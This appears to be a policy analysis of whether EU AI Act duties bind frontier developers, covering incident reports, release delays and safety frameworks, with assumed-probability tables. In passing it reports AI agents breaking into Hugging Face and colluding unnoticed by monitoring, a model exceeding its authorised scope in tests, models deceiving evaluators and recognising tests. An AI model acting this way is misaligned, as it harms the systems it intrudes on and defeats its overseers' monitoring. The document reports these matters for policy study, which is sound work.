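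The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. The reports go to the AI Office and national authorities and are not public, so outsiders depend on what officials choose to confirm.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office but not the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had sent no formal report on RubyGems. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to send one, because the Act doesn't specify exactly how serious an incident must be to require a report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret the duty narrowly.

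Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not. But Fortune had written on 7 September that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report, and TNW attributes the confirmation to Regnier by name. OpenAI very probably did file one. Regnier wouldn't say when, so outsiders can't tell whether the company reported promptly or only after researchers had exposed the incident. Less is known about Anthropic's reports, beyond Virkkunen's statement in November that it too had reported incidents.

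American law probably doesn't explain why OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in. Arnold and Llerena examined the reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. They conclude that the break-in arguably fits none of them. OpenAI therefore probably reported it because of the AI Act and the Code, or to keep the goodwill of a regulator that was about to gain new powers. Either way, the report doesn't show that the next test was any safer.

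Reporting deadlines also achieve little when the developer doesn't notice the incident. According to Küsters, OpenAI's monitoring missed the cooperation among its agents, and an unrelated outage revealed it about two months later. Outside researchers discovered the use of the wiki. A deadline that starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident could even give it a reason not to look too closely.

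If developers improved their monitoring to meet the reporting duty, that would be much stronger evidence that the rules bind than the reports themselves. In mid-September OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster reporting of misalignment (models acting in ways their developer did not intend). The announcement followed press investigations, public criticism from AI companies' staff and a warning from the Commission, so it is hard to attribute to the AI Act alone.

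### Four ways the dispute could end

The table starts from the 46% belief reached after the AI Office's November questions, and all its probabilities are assumed. Acceptance here means a developer reports an incident involving only unreleased models and no developer challenges the Act's reach.

| Position on 31 December 2027 | Probability if the rules bind | Probability if they do not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after, from 46% |
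|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers accept the Commission's reading | 24% | 16% | 1.5 | 56% |
| A court limits the duties to models on the market | 2% | 2% | 1 | 46% |
| The EU adopts a law that covers testing | 8% | 10% | 0.8 | 41% |
| The question remains undecided | 66% | 72% | 0.92 | 44% |

If developers accepted the Commission's reading, that would show they no longer treat testing as outside the law. The ratio is only 1.5 because a company can accept that reading and only have to file a few reports. A change in the tests themselves would be more convincing. Pandit mentioned restrictions on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems, and a developer that kept such a restriction even though it slowed research would be giving up something valuable. If that change has already been counted as a response to the AI Office's questions, it shouldn't be counted again here.

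A narrow court ruling on Article 2(8) should hardly change the belief that the rules had bound anyone by then, because judges would interpret the text the same way whether or not developers had already improved their sandboxes. It would change forecasts for later years, since developers could test unreleased models without owing these duties, though the duties for released models would remain. A judgment before 2028 is very unlikely.

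A new law would suggest that legislators had found the existing rules inadequate, so the ratio is slightly below 1. But another serious break-in could also lead to a new law, even if the current rules were working well for released models. Either way, the law would make the rules more likely to bind at the testing stage once it took effect.

Leaving the question undecided could suit the Commission, because cautious developers might behave as though the Act covered their tests and the Commission would avoid the risk of losing in court. But a developer confident in its lawyers could carry on as before. The uncertainty would probably influence already careful companies more than others, and outsiders would learn little from it.

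### Models that stay inside the company

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model available only within the company that developed it, and describes autonomous AI research as one of the most consequential uses of such models. Arnold and Llerena expect developers' internal models to be more capable than their public ones in most cases, and note that the internal models may run with fewer safeguards. If the Act covers a model only from its release, developers could use the most capable models in existence daily for months without the Act covering them.

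A company would find it harder to invoke the exclusion in Recital 97 for a model its engineers rely on daily to write its software than for one it is only testing, because it is no longer using the model solely for research. The Act separately excludes models that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research. A developer might claim this exclusion for a model that conducts AI experiments, but the claim would be weak if the model also helped build products for sale.

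The Commission's position is that the exception for internal processes doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. This supports applying the rules during testing, but it may not be enough, because the absence of an exception doesn't by itself place a model on the EU market. Article 3(11) treats a company's own use of an AI system as putting it into service, but only if that use is in the EU. The Act might therefore cover a developer whose staff used an internal model in Dublin, but not one that kept the model in California.

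A narrow reading would also give developers a reason to keep a model internal for longer. A company could use the model to speed up its own research while avoiding the duties that come with a release. The rules would then bind in the sense that they changed what the company did, but they would have moved the risk to where regulators see less of it.

A developer that sent the AI Office a risk assessment for a model it used internally and had no plans to sell would show that it accepted that its EU duties apply before release. California already requires summaries of the risks from internal use, so the developer might have written the assessment for that reason alone, but this would be a much weaker explanation for sending it to the AI Office.

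## Release dates and safeguards for users in the EU

Outsiders can't observe how a developer uses a model internally, but they can see when and where the developer releases it, and with which features. A developer that withheld a model from the EU because of the AI Act, or gave European users a more restricted version, would probably lose money, and anyone could notice the difference by comparing an account in Paris with one in New York. However, some American AI products reached Europe late even before the Act placed any duties on models, so a late release counts as evidence only once the reason for the delay is known.

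### How often models have reached the EU late

The best figures come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% (roughly 41) reached the EU later than the US or not at all, and 7% (roughly 26) were late to or missing from the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

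Using public sources, the researchers tentatively attributed 56 of 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data-protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its limits on training with personal data, and it seemed to affect images, audio and live video more than text. Euronews (2026) overstated its effect by blaming data-protection rules for the whole 11%, which includes delays with other causes.

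The EU had to wait only once for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. It waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, although European programmers could build on the model as soon as American ones could. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model.

The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. But the Act's duties for models applied during only the last ten months of their data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. According to Figueiredo (2026), the researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later. The study leaves out xAI and has not been formally peer reviewed.

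### Releases since August 2025

The GovAI researchers found no publicly released model that was delayed in or withheld from the EU in the first five months of 2026. The table lists individual releases alongside that result. The date for xAI's Grok 4.6 comes from 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6, claiming GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5-level intelligence* (2026). Where the EU date is "unconfirmed", the model may well have been available there on the first day. A dash indicates no claim about missing features or reasons.

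| Release | First release | Availability in the EU | Missing in the EU | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | unconfirmed | – | – |
| Public models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | January to May 2026 | no delay behind the US | no whole model | none needed |
| Anthropic, Mythos | April 2026, selected partners only | no EU body had access in May | general access, as in the US | risk of misuse |
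| Anthropic, Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | off worldwide from 12 June, back from 1 July | the whole model for 19 days | US export-control order |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | June 2026, selected partners only | one EU agency, confirmed 10 September | general access, as in the US | US order for the June shutdown |
| xAI, Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | unconfirmed | – | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | one EU agency within about a week; public date unconfirmed | – | – |
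| Meta, Muse (an agent, not a model) | 8 September 2026 | absent on 8 October | the whole product | none known |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | unconfirmed | – | – |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | announced 30 September 2026 | unconfirmed | – | – |
| Meta, Muse Wonder | by 12 October 2026 | unconfirmed | – | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | planned for October 2026, then shelved | not released | the whole model, as everywhere | internal safety tests, according to press reports |

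None of the reasons in the last column is the AI Act.

If Muse Wonder is a model with systemic risk, the Act explains little about Meta's decision to keep it proprietary. The Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover such models, so Meta would have had the same documentation duties whether or not it published the weights. Before the decision, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that whether Meta published the model's weights would determine how it files in Europe. Meta then kept Muse Wonder proprietary and published the weights of a different model, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

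### Using other countries to find the cause

Knowing which other countries lack a product can help explain why the EU lacks it. The UK is the most useful comparison because it kept data-protection law similar to the EU's but has neither the AI Act nor the Digital Markets Act (DMA). If a product is missing in both places, the most likely explanation is data-protection law or the company's own choice. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's video generator Sora was unavailable in both the EU and the UK (Fortune, 2025).

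If a product is missing only in the EU, that suggests the AI Act or the DMA is the cause. The DMA's main duties apply only to companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, such as Apple, Google and Meta, so the DMA is unlikely to explain a gap at any other developer. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked delays at Apple to the DMA, at OpenAI to the AI Act and at Meta to data-protection law. The AI Act's duties for models began nine months after it wrote this, so OpenAI could at most have been acting in anticipation of them.

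If a product is unavailable everywhere outside the US, plausible causes include American export controls and an ordinary launch that starts in the US.

The places left out of a release sometimes indicate which kind of law was responsible. When Meta tested facial recognition for verifying users' identity in 2024, it left out the EU, the UK, Texas and Illinois, according to Taylor Wessing. Both states have laws on biometric data, so the common factor was almost certainly privacy law. Comparing Europe with the US as a whole would not have shown this.

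### Meta's multimodal Llama models

The UK comparison can also mislead, as it would have in 2024. That June the Irish Data Protection Commission asked Meta to delay training its models on posts by adult European users of Facebook and Instagram. A month later Meta said it would withhold its new multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU. The text-only models stayed available there. Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", as quoted in Engadget's *Meta AI is coming to Europe this week*.

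Meta planned to release the same multimodal models in the UK despite the similar law there, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. Meta's complaint was about privacy regulators, although by the simple rule this EU-only gap would point to the AI Act or the DMA. The EU and the UK differed in how they enforced their laws. GovAI's researchers likewise think the EU has a higher rate of delays because it enforces its rules more aggressively and has been slow to clarify how data-protection law applies to language models.

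The dispute then eased. According to Meta, a panel of EU privacy regulators affirmed in December 2024 that the company's original approach met its legal obligations. Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025) announced the March 2025 launch of its assistant, Meta AI, in 41 European countries. The first version answered only text queries, and Meta said it hoped to reach "parity with the US" over time. Fortune (2025) reported that in April Meta went ahead with training on European users' public posts, but not their private messages. Meta is among the companies for which GovAI found no late public model in early 2026.

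Meta both withheld the models and relented before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for models took effect. The episode still shows that a large developer will give up European users, at least for a while, when it dislikes a legal risk, and that clearer guidance can bring a product back without a change in the law.

### Meta's Muse agent

Meta's Muse, a personal agent that can send emails and shop for its user, is the clearest case of a product launching without Europe since the Commission's enforcement powers began. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported the launch on 8 September. Quintet (2026), in *Meta Just Launched Muse, a Personal AI Agent*, noted that Canada didn't have it that day either. Ogouchi (2026), in *Muse de Meta passe à la vitesse supérieure*, reported that a month later it was available only in the US and Canada. It reached the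 UK on 24 November.

An observer would therefore have drawn a different conclusion about the cause at each date. In September the product was unavailable everywhere outside the US, although no export order applied to it. In October it was unavailable in both the EU and the UK, which suggests privacy law was the cause. If it was still unavailable in the EU at the end of November, as seems likely, an EU-only rule had begun to look like the cause.

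The UK launch makes the AI Act a less likely cause. It came 11 weeks after the American one, and Britain's data-protection and competition regulators talked to Meta beforehand. Meta changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer, according to the competition regulator's chief executive in LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta's AI assistant*. It also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the data-protection regulator, as The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* reported. Meta was therefore dealing with privacy and consumer law in a country without the AI Act. TechRepublic's *Meta's Personal AI Agents Face EU Data and Profiling Rules* had predicted in August that privacy and platform rules would be the hurdle in the EU, though this was the outlet's view, not Meta's.

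Muse runs on the model Muse Spark, according to The Paypers. Meta released Muse Spark in April, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026), during a period in which GovAI found no public model missing from the EU. If Muse Spark was already on the EU market, Meta already had to meet the Act's duties for that model, and keeping the agent out of the EU would not have avoided them. Other parts of the Act, such as the rules on chatbots, could still have played some role.

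### Before and after 2 August 2026

Delays were becoming rarer well before the Commission could fine anyone. GovAI's dataset averages about 20 releases every five months. If each release had an 11% chance of a delay, the chance of no delays among 20 would be 0.89²⁰, or about 10%. The absence of delays in early 2026 is therefore probably a real improvement rather than luck. The researchers suggest that companies' compliance teams had matured and that regulators had clarified how data-protection law applies.

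This trend makes a simple comparison of dates unreliable. If delays stay rare after August, the Act may have had no effect on release dates, or it may have slowed an improvement that would otherwise have continued. If delays increase, the number will probably be too small to interpret. If the true rate stayed at 5%, for example, the chance of at least two delays among 20 releases would still be 26%, so two delayed models in the first months of enforcement would not show that the new powers had caused the delays.

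The comparison shows little so far, because the only established gap on the later side is for Muse, which is an agent. It will be more useful by the end of 2027, after 17 months of releases under enforcement. Someone would have to record each EU release date at the time, because companies often describe a launch as global and list the excluded countries in a footnote.

### How the EU waited for Mythos

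Critics of the EU's position often mention Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and described as better than humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic did not release the model to the public anywhere, but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that in May, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only public body in Europe able to test it directly. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access. The Commission's power to demand access was still months from taking effect when The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* observed that the Commission had not yet used its powers under the AI Act.

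Anthropic told the Commission at the end of May that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On 17 June, the think tank CEPS counted ENISA among the recipients in *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), but the agency was still waiting for access.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the US and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for every customer, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the company disagreed that this justified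 a recall.

An export control thus removed a product from Americans as well as Europeans. Only Mythos 5 later followed the expected pattern of being available only in the US. About 100 American organisations regained access to it in late June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

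The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. This was 101 days after Bloomberg reported the agreement on 1 June. The American export order was an important cause of the delay, but it can't account for all of it, because it was in force for only 18 of those days and the US lifted it 72 days before the Commission's confirmation. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* gives two reasons for the rest of the wait: negotiations over the nature and scope of ENISA's access were long, and Mythos 5 returned only to approved American organisations.

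The AI Act played little visible part in this. Mythos 5 was never on general sale, so its absence from the market was not specific to the EU. ENISA had access under a voluntary arrangement for defensive use, whereas a compulsory evaluation would have required a Commission decision under Article 92. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* presents the case as an early example of the Act being applied and cites Article 55, but that article sets duties for developers and gives no power to inspect models.

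Supporters of the Act could point out that access came 39 days after the Commission gained its powers, and that the Commission had said it would seek access to models if necessary. The threat may have helped end the negotiations. But members of the European Parliament had also been pressing for access since May, and the Commission has not said whether pressure made a difference.

The comparison with OpenAI is no clearer. ENISA had access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release in September, after the powers took effect. But OpenAI had already offered the Commission another restricted model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, in May, before they did, so its speed in September may reflect its own approach to Brussels more than the law. ENISA also has no access to the newer Mythos 5.1, but that limit isn't specific to the EU, since the British institute doesn't have access either, according to an insider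 quoted by Techzine.

### When a model arrives everywhere on the same day

The Act may have affected a model's release even if the model comes out on the same day in Europe and the US. Suppose the Act leads a developer to spend three more weeks testing a model. If the developer delays only the European release, the effect is visible as a three-week gap. If it delays the release everywhere, there is no gap, although the rule has affected far more people. A difference-in-differences comparison would then miss the effect, because the US would no longer be an unaffected control group and subtracting its delay would cancel out Europe's.

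Developers have good reasons to choose the second course. They normally test a model once rather than separately for each country. A safeguard trained into the model's weights applies everywhere those weights are used, and a second version for Europe would need its own tests and maintenance. Features, terms of use and the data a product collects are much easier to vary by country, which may be why data-protection law has produced visible gaps. The AI Act's duties on testing and security could change a developer's work considerably without producing such gaps.

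Models would also be released everywhere at once if the Act required only what developers already did, so release dates can't distinguish these two cases. The time between the end of training and release, or the number of weeks outside evaluators had with the model, would be better evidence if developers' safety documents gave these figures for successive models.

### Safeguards, access limits and terms

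With Fable 5, Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study and stop attempts to get around the model's protections, and it admitted that this carried "real costs for us with customers". The requirement would be strong evidence that EU rules bind developers if the Act had caused it, but it applied to all customers and came before the Commission's powers took effect, and Anthropic attributed it to its own strategy against misuse. It is also in tension with European data-protection law, which favours keeping less data. Anthropic named the American government and the British institute among those who tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, but no EU body.

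The limits on Mythos are more closely connected to EU rules. *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, a legal article on Mondaq, argues that releasing a model in stages to vetted users is just the sort of measure that the guidance on reducing systemic risk suggests. Anthropic has signed the Code of Practice, so it may have had the Code in mind. But its stated reasons, to reduce misuse and give defenders time to prepare, would have applied without it.

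OpenAI credits the Act for one worldwide change, its publication of training summaries, but this is only paperwork. Meta AI's text-only launch in Europe did treat European and American users differently, but it came before the Act's duties for models applied and had more to do with privacy.

More persuasive evidence would resemble the UK's dealings with Meta over Muse. There, a regulator said publicly that its talks with Meta had led the company to change its terms, and said in which direction. If the AI Office made such a statement about a frontier model, outsiders could compare the old and new terms and check whether customers elsewhere got the same change. An EU-only limit aimed at manipulation, a risk the American state laws leave out, would be especially useful evidence. For example, a developer might switch off a feature for writing personalised political messages in the EU alone and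 explain that it could not reduce the risk enough.

Some EU-only terms would be weaker evidence. A licence clause that bars European companies from using a model is easy to write, and it may only keep the developer from counting as the model's provider in the EU. A later release to EU users would be ambiguous for the reasons Muse illustrates.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Giving up the release of a leading model is about as big a sacrifice as a developer can make, so a supporter of the Act might want to count it as evidence that the Act binds developers.

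The timing seems to support the view that EU rules influenced OpenAI's decision to shelve the model. The reports appeared on 28 September, five weeks after the AI Office began asking leading developers about their security, reportedly including their safeguards against models taking unauthorized actions. Shelving the model also fits OpenAI's commitments under the Code.

But the failed tests are enough to explain the decision. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and a similar failure would have hurt the company's standing with customers and the US government. California's law also requires OpenAI to follow its own published framework. And because the shelving was worldwide, comparing users inside and outside the EU can't show what OpenAI would have done without European rules.

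Suppose a company in this position would shelve such a model 55% of the time if the rules bind and 50% of the time if they do not. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.1, which would raise the 46% estimate reached after the AI Office's November questions to 48%. The increase should be even smaller if the reader has already counted OpenAI's other reactions to the break-ins.

This conclusion could change if OpenAI released the model in the US but withheld it from the EU while finishing a risk assessment for the AI Office, since the delay would suggest that the Act affected the release. A document written before the decision that gave the Code's limits as the reason for the delay would be stronger evidence.

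### How each pattern should shift the estimate

The table applies to leading models, so it leaves out agents such as Muse. It covers what outsiders might see by 31 December 2027, and its starting probability is 46%. If several rows apply, only the lowest one counts. All the probabilities are assumed.

| Pattern | Probability if the rules bind | Probability if they do not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after, from 46% |
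|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models reach the EU and the US together | 44% | 56% | 0.79 | 40% |
| A model is missing everywhere outside the US | 11% | 11% | 1 | 46% |
| A model is missing in the EU and the UK | 16% | 18% | 0.89 | 43% |
| A model is missing only in the EU, and the cause is unclear | 17% | 12% | 1.42 | 55% |
| A developer delays or restricts a model, in the EU or worldwide, and credits a specific duty under the Act | 12% | 3% | 4 | 77% |

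Simultaneous releases in Europe and America lower the estimate by only six points, because most of the ways the rules could bind would not create a gap between the two. A gap shared with the UK also lowers it slightly, because such a gap has other likely causes and that row of the table applies only when no stronger evidence has appeared.

If a developer delays or withholds a model only in the EU without explaining why, the probability that EU AI rules bind frontier developers should rise moderately. It should rise more if the developer is not a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the model handles only text, because the DMA and data-protection law are then less likely explanations. If the developer is Meta and the model works with images or voices, the probability should barely change (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

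The last row depends on how believable the company's explanation is. Companies are often tempted to blame the law for a late product, and American companies also have a political reason to do so while the US government is attacking European technology rules. If the chance of a company falsely blaming the law were 6% instead of 3%, the ratio would fall to 2 and the estimate would reach only 63%. An explanation is more believable when the company names the article of the law, the missing test or safeguard, and the date it expects to finish the work, because the AI Office can contradict a false account and outsiders can check whether the model is released once the work is done.

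## What developers' safety frameworks and Model Reports contain

A developer's safety documents might show that the AI Act led it to test a model for longer before releasing it worldwide, which release dates won't show. For signatories, these documents are the company-wide Safety and Security Framework and the Model Reports. They are evidence that the rules bind a developer only if they show that it changed a test, a safeguard or a release.

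### The Framework

A Framework centers on its acceptance criteria, the standards by which a company decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a signatory divides each risk into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company also describes the safeguards each tier would require, estimates when one of its models will first reach a higher tier than any has so far, and explains whether governments or other outsiders can influence its decision to go ahead with a model.

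Every signatory must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each, it writes scenarios of how the harm might occur, such as a novice using the model to grow a pathogen. It must use tiers as criteria for these four risks, but can use other criteria for some other risks.

The company must also build in a safety margin, because tests can understate what a model can do. Suppose a tier begins where a model completes 50% of a set of expert hacking tasks, and a new model completes 45%. If users of earlier models got results up to ten percentage points better than the company got in its own tests, an adequate margin would put the new model in that tier.

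A signatory to the Code may develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the risks, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary. The Code goes further than the Act here, because Article 55 contains no such stopping rule. But each company sets its own threshold for acceptable risk, and the rule would never stop a release if that threshold were high enough.

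### The Model Report

A Model Report applies the Framework to one model. It must contain:

- the reasons why the company considers the risks acceptable, its safety margins, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- all the test results that matter for understanding the risks, how the company ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
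- the access, time and other resources that internal and outside evaluators had;
- the safeguards, their known limits, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The report also includes a specification of how the company intends the model to behave. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* notes that this formalises an existing practice, since OpenAI and Anthropic already published such specifications.

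The rules on outside evaluators are more demanding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code, qualified outside evaluators must test the model unless it is about as safe as an earlier one or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable. They should get adequate access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

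After release, signatories monitor how people use the model and give independent researchers free access to it. They can't retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. They must also publish their criteria for choosing these researchers. Outsiders can check this easily, and California's law doesn't require it.

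### Deadlines and publication

| Step | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|
| Company approves its Framework | within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release in the EU |
| AI Office receives the Framework | five business days after approval |
| Company reviews the Framework | every 12 months, or sooner if an incident or other change casts doubt on it |
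| AI Office receives the Model Report | by the time of release in the EU |
| Company updates the report on its most capable models | every six months, with exceptions |
| AI Office receives an updated report | five business days after approval |
| Public summaries | no fixed date |

The AI Office may therefore first see a Model Report on the day the model goes on sale. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. The AI Office doesn't approve the report before release, so any changes it asks for will usually appear in an update.

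The AI Office receives unredacted safety frameworks and Model Reports, though national security laws may require redactions in the Model Reports. Companies publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Outsiders therefore rely on these summaries and on the system cards that companies publish anyway.

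### Four questions for a safety document

Four questions help to separate substance from form, with one point for each yes:

1. Did the company set a threshold before it tested the model?
2. Does it name an outside evaluator and describe adequate access?
3. Does it give results that could have stopped the release?
4. Does it record a decision that changed?

A framework can earn only the first two points, because it doesn't report on a particular model. A high score shows that a document has substance, but it shows that the EU caused that substance only if the company's score has risen since before August 2025 and other laws and the company's own policy don't explain the rise.

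### OpenAI's framework before and after

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary of its EU Framework that also serves as its framework under California's SB 53. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. It is therefore natural to compare the new document with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated in April 2025, less than four months before the EU duties began.

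The thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks hardly changed. In the 2026 document, a model reaches the top cyber tier if it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits" of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The 2025 framework defined its "Critical" level in almost the same words. The upper two tiers for biological and chemical threats also repeat the earlier text.

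OpenAI added tiers for loss of control. In 2025 it tracked only one part of this risk, a model's ability to improve AI systems. The new tiers also cover autonomy and deception. A model reaches the second tier if, among other things, it can reliably avoid detection across many kinds of test. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. California's SB 53 is a plausible cause of the new tiers, because OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes murder, assault, extortion and theft, the crimes listed in that law.

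Harmful manipulation is a better test of the EU's influence, since the state laws don't cover it. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first Preparedness Framework in 2023 and dropped it in April 2025. Manipulation returned in the 2026 document, very probably because the Code requires signatories to cover it. But OpenAI sets no tiers for it, calls its approach "exploratory", and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The Code doesn't allow a company to replace tiers with monitoring for any of the four named risks. The confidential Framework might contain tiers, but that seems unlikely, because OpenAI says its whole approach is at an early stage.

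Neither document earns the point for outside evaluation. OpenAI writes in the newer one that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", while the Code requires outside testing except in listed cases. Under the Code, a company can also skip a six-monthly update if its model's capabilities "have not changed", whereas OpenAI allows itself to skip one if they have not "materially changed". That is a sensible reading, since companies adjust their models constantly, but it gives OpenAI more discretion. The AI Office would have to decide whether to object.

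Some of the content is clearly specific to the EU. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, and OpenAI promises a plan to correct any failure to follow the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, includes a detailed checklist for assigning four roles: overseeing risk, managing it, monitoring how others manage it, and checking that the whole process works. OpenAI's summary names who oversees risk for the EU and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail. Appointing a board takes little effort, so the board's role would be good evidence that the rules bind OpenAI only if the board delayed or changed a release.

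OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 would earn the fourth point. After the Hugging Face break-in, it put its largest planned training run on hold and paused work on Astra, according to *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026).

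These changes are expensive, but the break-in is enough to explain them. But the Code requires a signatory to review its Framework and update its Model Report after an incident that undermines them, so it may have influenced how OpenAI responded. A dated changelog showing that the review led to a particular safeguard would make the case for that influence much stronger.

OpenAI presents its compliance largely as a continuation of earlier work. It says in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it has tested models extensively and published system cards "for years". Its *EU AI Act* help page directs customers to the same system cards and safety pages. The documents mostly support OpenAI's account, though the company has an obvious reason to say that it was responsible all along.

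### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, shows how much a developer could disclose before the EU duties began. Anthropic's tests could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with CBRN weapons in its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the company released it with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. The card also reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had advised against releasing an early version because it deceived so often, and that Anthropic had then worked on the problem. The card earns all four points, although Apollo tested only an early version.

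Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, also compares the model with thresholds set in advance, but some of its evidence is weaker. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability that the tests could no longer show it was below the next threshold. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Apollo again had access, but gave no formal assessment because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. The evidence is probably weaker because models improved faster than the tests, which the AI Act could hardly have prevented. The comparison gives no sign that the Act improved Anthropic's reporting.

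Google provides the strongest evidence for an EU effect. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had no threshold for manipulation, a risk the Code covers. The September 2025 version, published weeks after Google signed the Code, added one for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

But Google was already testing for manipulation before the EU required it. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini models for persuasion and deception. If we assume the new threshold was 1.3 times as likely with binding rules as without them, it would raise the 46% estimate reached after the AI Office's November questions to 53%.

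Meta, which hasn't signed the Code, had a framework with clear stopping rules before the duties began. In its *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025), it said it would stop developing a model that reached its "critical" threshold and would not release one that reached its "high" threshold. As written, these rules were as strict as those of many signatories, but they covered fewer risks.

| Framework | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
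|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | biological and chemical | yes | AI self-improvement only | no |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | mainly biological and chemical | yes | yes, mostly exploratory | named, but no tiers |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | yes | yes | yes | no |
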